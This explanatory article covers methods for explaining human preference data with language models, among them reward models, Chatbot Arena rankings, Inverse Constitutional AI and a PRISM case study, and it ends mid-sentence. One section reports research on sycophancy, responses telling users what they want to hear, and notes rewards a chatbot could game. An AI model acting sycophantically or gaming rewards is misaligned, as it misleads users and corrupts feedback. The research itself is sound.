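# Using language models to explain why groups of people prefer different texts

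## What preference data records and what an explanation of it would have to show

Preference data records which texts people choose over others. Companies that build chatbots collect it by showing someone two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use the results to train their models and to rank them against each other. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the two responses and a label marking the chosen one. The person choosing, called the annotator, may be a paid crowdworker or a visitor to a public website.

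*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives an example of two responses that people might well disagree about. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One response expresses hope that the support of the user's faith will bring strength, and the other is a reminder that healing takes time. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, see this pair, and Ana picks the religious response while Ben picks the secular one. The dataset gains two entries that are identical except for the label.

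The labels fit several explanations equally well. Ana may be religious and Ben not, which is the most obvious explanation. The responses also differ in manner, since one offers a wish and the other an instruction, so Ana could be an atheist who dislikes instructions in a moment of grief. It's also possible that Ben goes to church but doesn't care to hear about faith from a machine.

Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't record people's reasons, but repeated choices can make some explanations more likely than others. If Ana keeps choosing religious responses over hundreds of prompts, whether they are blunt or gentle, long or short, then her choices are more likely to reflect religion than tone or length. Since 2024, researchers have used this idea to build pipelines in which language models read thousands of choices and write short descriptions of what the choosers seem to have favoured.

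### How developers use the choices

Most training on preference data goes through a reward model. This is a neural network, usually a language model with an altered last layer, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, give the standard form:

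P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, R is the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

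Model rankings use nearly the same equation. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that opened in 2023 and later took the name LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then chooses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who built the site, fit one score per model, whereas a reward model gives one score per response (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The gap between two models' scores again sets the probability that one beats the other, and the leaderboard lists the models by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes on the site.

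A reward model can predict people's choices quite well but reveal little about why they made them. If it scores the religious response at 1.3 and the secular one at 0.4, it predicts that 71% of annotators will choose the religious one, but no part of the 0.9 gap stands for faith, warmth or length. Go and colleagues object that the model projects everything onto one scale, and an overseer cannot see which considerations moved the score. The single scale also hides disagreement. If half the annotators choose like Ana and half like Ben, training pushes the gap towards zero, which is also the gap for two responses that nobody can tell apart.

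No one should expect an explanation to predict every choice. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time on responses to general instructions, and that GPT-4 agreed with the humans 65% of the time. An explanation that predicts two thirds of such choices may do nearly as well as a second person would.

### Propose, apply, compare, keep

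Most pipelines for explaining preference data follow the same steps. A language model first reads some labeled pairs and proposes descriptions, often as principles, which are one-sentence rules for choosing, such as "select the response that acknowledges the user's faith". A language model called the LLM annotator then reads each pair without its label and judges, for each principle, which response fits it better or whether neither does. A program compares these judgments with people's choices. The researchers keep the principles that match well enough, preferably after checking them on pairs that weren't used to write them.

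*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, gathers the surviving principles into a short list called a constitution. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva, Milli and colleagues, instead first trains a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to learn numerical features of how responses differ, and then uses a language model to name them.

The method of proposing explanations and then checking them predates its use on preferences. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) aimed to describe how any two collections of text differ. They test a description on pairs of texts, one drawn at random from each collection. The score is the share of pairs in which the text judged to fit the description better comes from the collection it is supposed to characterise, so 50% means the description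 carries no information.

GPT-3 could read only five texts from each collection at a time, so the team ran it many times on different samples and collected 60 candidate descriptions. A question-answering model then tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, with each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first text. The system returned the five best candidates.

The benchmark was 54 classification datasets for which people had already described how the two classes differed. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no extra training and no checking step came close to the human description in 4 of the 54. The count rose to 17 with the checking step, to 33 when the proposing model was also trained on examples of the task, and to 41 with a larger model. So most of what a language model proposes after reading ten texts is wrong, or at least not what a person would say, and much of the pipeline's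 value comes from discarding proposals.

Preferences fit this scheme if the chosen responses form one collection and the rejected responses the other. Pairing the responses also helps, because two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic. A description like "is about cooking" can separate two collections of newspaper articles, but it will rarely separate two answers to a question about soup.

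The follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and tested a model's judgements against those of human raters. The paper defines a description's validity as the share of texts it fits in one collection minus the share it fits in the other. For airline reviews that "mention lack of legroom", the difference between two airlines was 0.38 by the model's judgements and 0.16 by the human raters'. For a description of presidential speeches on immigrants, the figures were 0.19 and 0.09. The model ranked the descriptions much as people did (a rank correlation of 0.71) but found larger differences. Part of the excess may come from selection, since the system computed its figures on the same texts it had used to pick the descriptions. The model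 was also weak by present standards. Even so, the numbers from any such pipeline measure how an LLM annotator reads the texts, so how people read them needs a separate check.

### Studies that fix the traits in advance

An older approach skips the proposing step. The researchers write the list of traits themselves and ask only which of them people prefer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this to find out whether human choices reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each trait became +1, −1 or 0 for each pair. A logistic regression then gave each trait a weight and added them up:

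P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φ is the trait's value and α its weight. On pairs the regression had not seen, it picked the chosen response 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. So 23 legible numbers did nearly as well as the black box. A single trait moved the probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive traits, though not always the top one.

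Go and colleagues used the same structure for a different purpose, to build a reward model that a chatbot could not easily game. They had a language model score each response on 13 qualities, including readability and factuality, then added the response's length and fitted a weight for each of the 14 features. When they used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, another language model judged the pick better than a random response 74% of the time. The figure was 59% for a conventional reward model built on the same network.

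A fixed list of traits makes results comparable across datasets and lets researchers define each trait carefully. But, as Movva and colleagues object, it cannot reveal a trait that nobody thought to list. Omitting a trait can also distort the results for the traits that are listed. If the list includes "empathetic" but nothing about religion, empathy will appear to explain Ana's choices whenever the religious responses are also the warmer ones, and nothing in the output will show the mistake.

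The sycophancy result shows how much the definition of a trait matters. Agreeing with a user who is right is good service, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' claims by whether they were valid before comparing the chosen and rejected responses. A language model graded every response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

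In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was deserved. But people also favored agreement in other cases, with a gap of 14.7 points for contested moral claims in HH-RLHF and 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. Even so, "people prefer responses that agree with them" can predict choices well and be a poor explanation of why people made them.

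### Coverage and accuracy

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how a principle performs on a dataset. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies, meaning that the LLM annotator names one of the two responses instead of answering "neither". Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the named response is the one the human annotator chose.

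If an LLM annotator applies the principle "select the response that gives concrete advice" to 1,000 pairs and finds a difference in concreteness in 400 of them, the principle's coverage is 40%. If people chose the more concrete response in 240 of those 400 pairs, its accuracy is 60%.

Neither accuracy nor coverage means much alone. Someone who followed this principle where it applied and tossed a coin elsewhere would get about 540 of the 1,000 choices right. A principle with 90% accuracy and 5% coverage is much more accurate but explains less of the data. It gets 45 of its 50 pairs right, and coin tosses for the other 950 bring the total to about 520.

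The number of pairs behind the percentage also matters. Random guessing on 400 pairs would score more than five points away from 50% only about one time in twenty, so a score of 60% is hard to attribute to chance. With 40 pairs, chance could easily produce 60%. A pipeline that tests several hundred principles will also find a few that fit by chance, however high their individual scores, so the check on fresh pairs is necessary.

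### Three claims an explanation can make

The statement "these annotators favour concrete advice" may mean that concreteness predicts their choices, that favouring it distinguishes them from another group, or that concreteness caused their choices. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test. The principle, or the whole constitution, has to reproduce choices on pairs it was not written from, and do so more often than chance or a crude rule like "take the longer response" would. A reward model's score on the same pairs shows roughly how much is left unexplained. Prediction is enough for some purposes. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices, so a developer who wants to know what a chatbot will pick up from a dataset can work with correlations.

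A claim about how groups differ has to compare them. If the concreteness principle is 60% accurate for both younger and older annotators, it predicts both groups' choices but doesn't explain any difference between them. If it is 65% accurate for younger annotators and 50% for older ones, the groups may differ, provided the gap is larger than chance would produce given the number of people in each group. Even a thousand choices are weak evidence about a generation if only five people made them. Here too, testing many descriptions requires a stricter threshold. Zhong and colleagues had human raters check 21 promising descriptions from their 2023 system and kept 13 after correcting for the number of tests.

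The groups should also have faced the same choices, but often they faced different ones. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which participants from around the world wrote their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) reports that some topics came up more among some groups than others. Two groups can then seem to prefer different responses because they asked about different things.

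A failure to find a difference can be just as misleading, because preference data can't record disagreement about a kind of response that people were never shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained any response leaning towards traditional values.

The claim about causes requires the most evidence. The direct test is to change only one feature of a text. For example, a researcher could remove the reference to faith from the religious response to Ana's prompt, keep its tone and length, and check whether people who used to choose it still do. This is difficult because removing faith from a condolence tends to remove some of its warmth too. Without such a test, other explanations remain possible. Zhong and colleagues give an example from their own results, where women's accounts of happy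 moments mentioned children or family more often than men's did. Family may matter more to the women who wrote them, or women may mention people of all kinds more often, including family.

Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. PRISM participants rated how much qualities such as good writing had mattered to their choice of model, and annotators for Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset wrote explanations for 44% of their comparisons. These self-reports are better evidence than the label alone, but people are not always good at reporting why they did something.

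### The datasets

Most of the choices that researchers have tried to explain with language models come from six datasets. Four have already been mentioned. The other two are AlpacaEval, which grew out of work by Dubois and colleagues, and MultiPref, in which experts and ordinary crowdworkers judge the same pairs of texts.

| Dataset | Who chose | What they compared | Information about the annotators |
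|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | Responses from up to four models to their own prompt, rated on a sliding scale | Detailed: demographics, values in their own words, stated preferences, ratings of why they chose |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site, about 90,000 by January 2024 | Two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt | Language of the conversation; no demographic profile |
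| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Four responses, most of them from a model prompted for diverse values | Country, age, gender and ethnicity; written reasons for 44% of comparisons |
| HH-RLHF | Somewhat over 100 crowdworkers | Two responses from an AI assistant | None that links a choice to a person |
| MultiPref | Experts and ordinary crowdworkers | Two models' responses to the same prompt | Whether the annotator was an expert |
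| AlpacaEval | Four annotators for each of 648 pairs | Two models' responses to the same instruction | Little, but four choices per pair allow a measure of agreement |

The information in the last column limits what each dataset can be used to show. Researchers can use HH-RLHF to test whether a principle predicts choices, but not whether older and younger annotators differ, because the release does not identify which labels came from the same person. The number of annotators is also uncertain, since Zhang and colleagues count 115 and Chiang and colleagues count 143.

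The annotators also had different tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, while Chatbot Arena visitors vote on answers to questions they actually had. They suggest that Community Alignment may have made its annotators more alert to values. When the same principle is accurate in one of these datasets and useless in another, the reason may therefore be a difference in what annotators were asked as well as a difference between the people.

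## Inverse Constitutional AI, which writes principles from pairs of texts

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) reverses constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own responses and then to rank new ones. The revisions and rankings become training data. ICAI starts with preference data, which records choices between texts, and works back to principles that could explain those choices.

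Findeis and colleagues write this task as an optimisation problem:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a constitution, |c| is the number of principles in it, and n is the maximum allowed, usually five. The original choices are p_o, and p_M(c) are the choices a language model M makes on the same pairs when given the constitution. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, also called the constitution's reconstruction accuracy.

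Without the limit n, a constitution could contain a separate rule for every pair and so reproduce all the choices without explaining them. Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a lossy compression of the dataset, since five sentences can't capture everything that influenced hundreds of decisions.

Agreement also depends on the model M, which still has to choose between the texts when two principles conflict or none applies. Clifford and colleagues use "executor" to mean whatever turns a constitution into one choice per pair. In the ICAI experiments the executor is a language model, so each agreement figure measures the constitution and the model together.

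### Five steps from choices to a constitution

ICAI evaluates each candidate principle separately and combines the best into a constitution. Trying every possible constitution is impractical, because 100 candidates can form about 75 million sets of five. Suppose ICAI starts from 200 preference pairs, and in one of them a user asked how to sleep better. The chosen response suggests leaving the phone in another room, and the rejected one recommends good sleep habits.

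To generate candidates, a language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. It does this once with a prompt that asks for likely rules, and again with a prompt that says the selection was meant to find bad responses and asks for rules that name a bad trait. The method uses two prompts because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule in early trials. For the sleep question, the model might propose "select the response that suggests a specific action", "select the response that mentions phones" and "select the response that is shorter".

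Two hundred pairs yield many near-duplicate principles, so the next step is to cluster them. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means uses these numbers to group the principles. "Suggests a specific action" is grouped with "offers practical steps" and "tells the user what to do", which the language model wrote for other pairs. The program then keeps one principle chosen at random from each group, in this case "suggests a specific action", and discards the rest.

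The LLM annotator now tests the remaining principles on all 200 pairs, several principles at a time. It finds that the responses differ in specific actions in 90 pairs. It picks the response that people chose in 58 of those pairs and the rejected one in the other 32. The principle about specific actions therefore has 45% coverage and 64% accuracy.

In the last step, the program drops any principle that gets no more pairs right than wrong or has coverage below 10%. It would drop "mentions phones" if that principle reached this stage and applied to four pairs, and "is shorter" if it applied to 190 pairs and was right on only 92. The program ranks the remaining principles by correct votes minus incorrect votes. "Suggests a specific action" scores 58 − 32 = 26, and if only two principles score higher, it takes third place in a constitution of five.

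This ranking combines the two measures from the previous section:

correct − incorrect = number of pairs × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

On 1,000 pairs, the concrete-advice principle from that section scores 80. The more accurate principle, which covers only 5% of the pairs, scores 40, and the 10% floor would remove it anyway.

The floor keeps out rules that fit a handful of pairs by luck, but it also removes real preferences that matter only in rare conversations. A strong preference for religious condolences would be left out of the constitution unless at least a tenth of the pairs differed in religious content. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes social and cultural biases harder to find than stylistic ones, and suggest looking beyond the top principles to those that predict choices well in a small part of the data.

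### Where the steps can go wrong

No step after generation rewrites the principles, so the constitution can be no better than the model's guesses from single pairs. Henneking and Beger (2025) reran the pipeline in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* and found that many candidate principles were too specific to the pair they came from. One favoured the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Random sampling makes this worse, because a principle about hot sauce can be chosen to represent a group of more general ones.

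They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles, and chose the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of drawing one at random. Agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8% on 500 test pairs from UltraFeedback, selected so that the two responses had clearly different numerical ratings. On 500 ordinary pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, which more closely resemble what a researcher would want to explain, agreement was essentially unchanged, going from 60.65% to 60.55%. ICAI+, a later refinement by Clifford and colleagues, rewrites middling principles using examples where they fail.

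Another approach is to cluster the pairs first and then write the principles. Kostolansky (2024) independently came up with the same name and much the same problem in the MIT thesis *Inverse Constitutional AI*, and tried this order on 5,000 pairs from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. He embedded each pair, grouped the embeddings into 2 to 20 clusters, and had a language model write principles for each cluster from ten examples. Another model then applied each principle to 30 other pairs from the same cluster.

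Average accuracy ranged from 52% to 68% depending on the settings. The best single cluster reached 83%, but that was the highest of many results on 30 pairs each, so luck probably helped. Kostolansky read the clusters and found that they mostly grouped conversations by topic rather than by what the annotators favoured. An embedding of a whole conversation mainly reflects its subject, and two responses on that subject differ little by comparison.

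He confirmed this with artificial labels. A model relabelled 10,000 pairs, half by a rule favouring the less harmful response and half by a rule favouring the more helpful one. If clustering had found the rules, each cluster would have contained mostly one kind of label, but nearly all contained about half of each. Kostolansky concluded that the approach fails to extract a constitution. Among other remedies, he proposed writing a principle for each pair and then clustering the principles, as Findeis and colleagues do.

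### Reproducing choices

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on data where they knew the rules. They built three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The first used rules that people and models don't generally lean strongly for or against, such as preferring stories about cats to stories about dogs. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third was the second with its labels reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the constitutions and applied each one to the 30 pairs it was based on.

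They then used human choices from AlpacaEval, labeling each pair with the majority choice of its four annotators. In each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs for writing the constitution and another 65 for testing it. They repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. A larger version of the flipped test used all 648 pairs, half for writing and half for testing. GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, wrote the constitutions.

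For comparison, the same model chose the better response in each pair without a constitution. The table gives the average agreement over six runs.

| Dataset | Model | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, colours and ice cream | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| The same, labels reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
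| AlpacaEval, original labels | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped labels | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval, flipped, larger run | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% |

The pipeline can recover a simple rule from the artificial datasets. For one dataset, the paper gives the rule as green over blue, yet the best-scoring constitution, at 97%, contains two principles favouring blue. It could hardly have scored so high if a third of the labels favoured green, so the paper's description probably has the colours reversed, and ICAI found the rule that the labels followed.

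That constitution also has two principles about ice cream flavour, which helps explain why the best number of principles was larger than the number of rules. In a separate test of constitution length, agreement averaged 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three principles could have covered the three rules, but only if none of them duplicated another.

### Why flipped labels make the better test

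With a constitution of five principles, GPT-4o agreed with 68.5% of AlpacaEval's original labels, and it did slightly better with no constitution. Its training had already taught it to favour the sort of answer that people like, so agreement could be high even with a useless constitution. The 68.5% therefore doesn't show that the five principles capture most of what the annotators favoured.

Henneking and Beger gave a model a constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, and had it choose between responses from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The model matched 56.6% of the annotators' choices. Agreement was only about four points higher, at 60.65%, with the constitution that ICAI had extracted from 1,000 pairs of the same data. Most of the ICAI constitution's advantage over chance could therefore have come from the model rather than from its principles.

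When the labels are flipped, the preferences GPT-4o learned in training usually lead it to the wrong choice, and without a constitution it matches only 26.9% of the labels. The constitution is its only source of information about the flipped preferences, so the rise to 66.4% is much better evidence that the constitution contains something learned from the data.

The constitutions may contain very little information about the annotators' preferences, though. When Findeis and colleagues reversed all of GPT-4o's unaided choices, the results matched 72.3% of the flipped labels, more than the constitutions did. Knowing only that these annotators "chose" the worse response therefore predicts the labels better than the five principles do. The principles often just restate that fact. One constitution, for example, favoured nonsensical logic, shallow analysis and answers that end abruptly. Findeis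 and colleagues suggest that a few such principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", which reverses its choices even on pairs that none of the principles covers.

The flipped test can show that a constitution changes a model's choices in the right direction, but not that each principle describes a separate preference. No real group of annotators is likely to have exactly the opposite preferences to GPT-4o. The paper also included a more realistic test on the two halves of HH-RLHF. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, wrote constitutions from 100 pairs in each half and then applied them to 1,000 other pairs. In both halves, the model matched the annotators' choices more often with a constitution written from that half than with none, but constitutions written from one half did not work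 well on the other. All the harmlessness constitutions contained principles against promoting illegal acts.

### How stable the results are

In the six small runs on flipped AlpacaEval labels, the constitutions scored between 54% and 72%. The larger run had a narrower range, 60% to 63%, so its average of 61% is the more reliable figure. A small reward model fine-tuned on the same training pairs reached 50%, which suggests that a written constitution can make better use of a few hundred choices. Findeis and colleagues expect a reward model trained on much more data to outperform the constitution.

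Results also depend on which model applies the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with the principles that GPT-4o had written for the small flipped runs. The team also gave two Claude models from Anthropic the flipped constitution that had scored best on its training pairs. On the test pairs, GPT-4o reached 70% with this constitution, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%. The constitution helped models that hadn't written it, but they still scored at least ten points below GPT-4o, and the test covered only one constitution.

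Another experiment removed parts of the pipeline. Replacing testing and filtering with a random choice of principles reduced agreement the most, from 66% to 41% on flipped AlpacaEval labels and from 87% to 52%, about chance, on the cats and colours data. Keeping duplicate principles mattered far less and even raised the flipped AlpacaEval score to 70%, perhaps because repetition helps to overcome a model's usual choices. As in the earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, much of the method's value comes from testing and filtering the proposals.

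The evidence on individual people is thin. The team picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 recorded choices and the other with 9, and generated constitutions of three principles for each. GPT-4o matched 10 of the first user's 12 choices without a constitution and about 11 on average with one. For the second user, it went from 8 of 9 to an average of 8.5. There were too few choices to set any aside for testing. One of the first user's constitutions included a principle about getting the history of The Beatles right, which might be a preference or just a record of one conversation. The paper's study of two regional groups in PRISM also had no separate test pairs.

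### Length, lists and neutrality

A public leaderboard built on votes rewards whatever voters prefer, including qualities its operators never intended to reward. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) presents ICAI partly as a way to discover what those qualities are. Testing many principles and looking at their scores is enough for this, without writing a full constitution.

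The original paper did this with 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini generated and tested 400 candidate principles, and the team picked by hand those that might indicate a bias. They then retested these principles on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. The table gives each principle's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

| Select the response that… | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
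|---|---|---|---|
| is "overly lengthy" | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of information | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| includes redundant information | 35.1% (3.0%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |

The numbered-list principle has the highest accuracy, but in PRISM it distinguishes the two responses in fewer than one pair in five. The length principle is less accurate but almost always applies. In PRISM, following the length principle and guessing at random when it didn't apply would get about 57% of the choices right, compared with 54% for the list principle. Length predicted choices even though PRISM's designers had instructed the models to keep their responses short to limit its effect.

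The wording of the length principle is misleading because, read literally, it describes people who like responses to be too long. The word "overly" may come from one of the two generating prompts, which requires rules that name a bad trait, and not from the annotators' preferences. Coverage was 97%, so the LLM annotator was probably just picking the longer response. People in all three datasets also tended to reject the response that repeated itself, which is further evidence against the literal reading. A preference for detail would fit both this result and the preference for longer responses.

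Preferences for neutrality seem to differ between the datasets. Annotators chose the more neutral response in 58% of roughly 3,500 relevant pairs in PRISM and 41% of roughly 500 in Chatbot Arena, so chance is unlikely to explain either figure. The 50% for AlpacaEval is almost uninformative because it comes from about 14 pairs.

This doesn't show that PRISM participants value neutrality more than Chatbot Arena visitors do. PRISM encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, and the neutrality principle applied to nearly half of its pairs but only a tenth of Chatbot Arena's. The same person could welcome a neutral answer about abortion and be annoyed by a neutral answer about which laptop to buy.

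### When several constitutions fit

Three of the six constitutions for AlpacaEval's original labels favoured verbose or redundant responses, and the first principle in the best-scoring one favoured redundant information. But in the bias study, which covered the whole dataset, annotators chose the more redundant response in only about 21 of the 47 pairs where GPT-4o-mini found a difference. That is too close to half to show that they disliked redundancy, but it doesn't suggest that they wanted it. The method may have selected the principle because redundant responses also tend to be long and detailed.

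Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can reproduce a dataset equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the more detailed response is also the longer one in 95 of 100 pairs, then "select the longer response" and "select the more detailed response" differ only on the other five, and an LLM annotator's mistakes could easily hide that difference.

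Kostolansky had the same problem with his relabelled data, because the rules for helpfulness and harmlessness often picked the same response. Where the two rules agreed, no method could have worked out from the labels which one had been used. Clifford and colleagues later reported that different ways of discovering principles can produce constitutions that differ substantially in content but reconstruct choices equally well. A high score therefore doesn't show that the annotators used the principles in the constitution, and Findeis and colleagues don't claim that it does.

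Inverse Constitutional AI argues that even an undesirable principle is worth knowing about. If "select the response that repeats itself" fits a dataset well, a reward model trained on that data could learn to reward repetition, whatever the annotators intended. A developer who sees the principle can inspect the pairs that support it, remove some of them, or collect others that contradict it.

This answer is useful to a developer, who can work with correlations, but much less useful to someone trying to understand people. Explaining why two groups choose differently requires separating length from detail, which the constitution can't do.

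A harmful principle in a constitution is a reason to look more closely at the data. But Findeis and colleagues warn that a constitution without harmful principles does not prove that the dataset is free of harmful preferences. The model that generates the principles may never have proposed a harmful one, or the coverage floor may have removed it.

The researchers worry more about choices made by a demographic group. If many explanations fit those choices, someone with a prejudice can run the pipeline until it produces a constitution that supports the prejudice, then present it as a finding about the group. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

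## Why two groups in the PRISM data liked different models

Findeis and colleagues used their method ICAI, which generates principles from pairs of texts, to explain why two demographic groups in the PRISM data made different choices. Kirk and colleagues had ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings, both overall and by region of birth, and some models ranked much higher or lower in one region than overall.

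The ranking comes from an imaginary random walk between models, in which the walker is more likely to move to a model that often beats the current one. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse, so Kirk and colleagues used only the 1,246 participants for whom they could include equal numbers of open, value-related and controversial conversations.

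Mistral-7b, a small open model from Mistral AI, ranked seven places higher among participants born in Africa than it did overall. Llama-2-7b, a model of similar size from Meta, ranked seven places lower among participants born in Asia. Kirk and colleagues offered no specific explanation for either result, so Findeis and colleagues looked for one. They call the regions only Group A and Group B, but their descriptions match these two results.

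### Who was in the groups

"Africa" here means 118 people, 91 of them born in South Africa and 19 in Nigeria. "Asia" means 60 people from 15 countries and territories, with no more than nine from any one of them. At least 42 of the 60 had moved away, since only 18 PRISM participants lived in Asia outside the Middle East, all of them in Japan or South Korea. Kirk and colleagues warn that grouping people by region risks treating a region as a culture.

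Group B may not even be these 60 people. If each had six conversations, with four of the 21 models responding in each, they would have seen Llama-2-7b about 69 times and presumably preferred it in some of them. But Findeis and colleagues found 80 pairs in which Group B rejected it. They may have defined Asia to include the Middle East, which Kirk and colleagues count separately. That would add 50 people, 47 of them born in Israel, and make 80 rejections plausible.

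The changes in rank may also be partly luck. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the scores were so noisy that the top ten models were nearly tied. With 21 models and nine regions of more than one person, there are 189 changes in rank, and the largest would seem striking even if birthplace made no difference. Among the 338 participants born in the US, the change that Kirk and colleagues single out is only four places. Chance would produce smaller changes in a larger group, but the US also counts for more in the overall ranking, which would make its changes smaller too. Drawing random groups of 118 and 60 people many times would show how often some model moves seven places by chance.

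### What ICAI found

For Group A, the team took the conversations in which participants preferred Mistral-7b's response to all the others, and paired that response with a randomly chosen losing one, which gave 30 pairs. For Group B, they took the 80 pairs in which participants preferred another model's response to Llama-2-7b's. GPT-4o wrote six constitutions of five principles for each group, and the team tested every constitution on both sets of pairs. The table shows average agreement with the participants' choices.

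| Constitution | Group A's 30 pairs | Group B's 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Written from Group A | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| Written from Group B | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Findeis and colleagues conclude that Group A strongly prefers concise responses, and that Group B's constitutions vary more but often include a preference for more detail. Of the six constitutions for each group, they print those with the highest, median and lowest agreement.

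Of Group A's 15 principles, 14 favour concise responses or oppose redundant and irrelevant material. The model kept proposing concision even though the prompt asked for rules specific to the texts and warned against generic ones, so something about these 30 pairs clearly suggested it.

Group B's constitutions are much less coherent. Only two of the 15 principles mention detail ("more detailed descriptions" and "more detailed steps"). Others favour responses that suggest talking to an employer, mention advanced technology or emphasise "freshness and deliciousness". The last presumably came from a conversation about food. Yet the LLM annotator must have applied it to at least eight of the 80 pairs, unless the team lowered the usual 10% coverage floor. The testing prompt may explain this, since it allows the answer "None" but also instructs the model to vote on every rule even when unsure.

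The constitutions also barely helped predict Group B's choices. The gain from 57.1% to 61.5% amounts to three or four more pairs out of 80, and the worst constitution reached 55%, below GPT-4o's score with no constitution.

### How much 30 or 80 pairs can show

All these figures come from the same pairs that ICAI used to write the constitutions. Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to set any aside, and considered this acceptable because they wanted to explain the data rather than predict new choices. But testing on the same pairs inflates the scores. If 100 principles each picked a response at random in all 30 pairs, about five of them would get at least 20 right. A pipeline that keeps the best-scoring principles would keep those five, though they would be right only about half the time on new pairs.

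Even a principle that the researchers had written beforehand would be hard to test on so few pairs. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n pairs is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a share near 50%, this gives:

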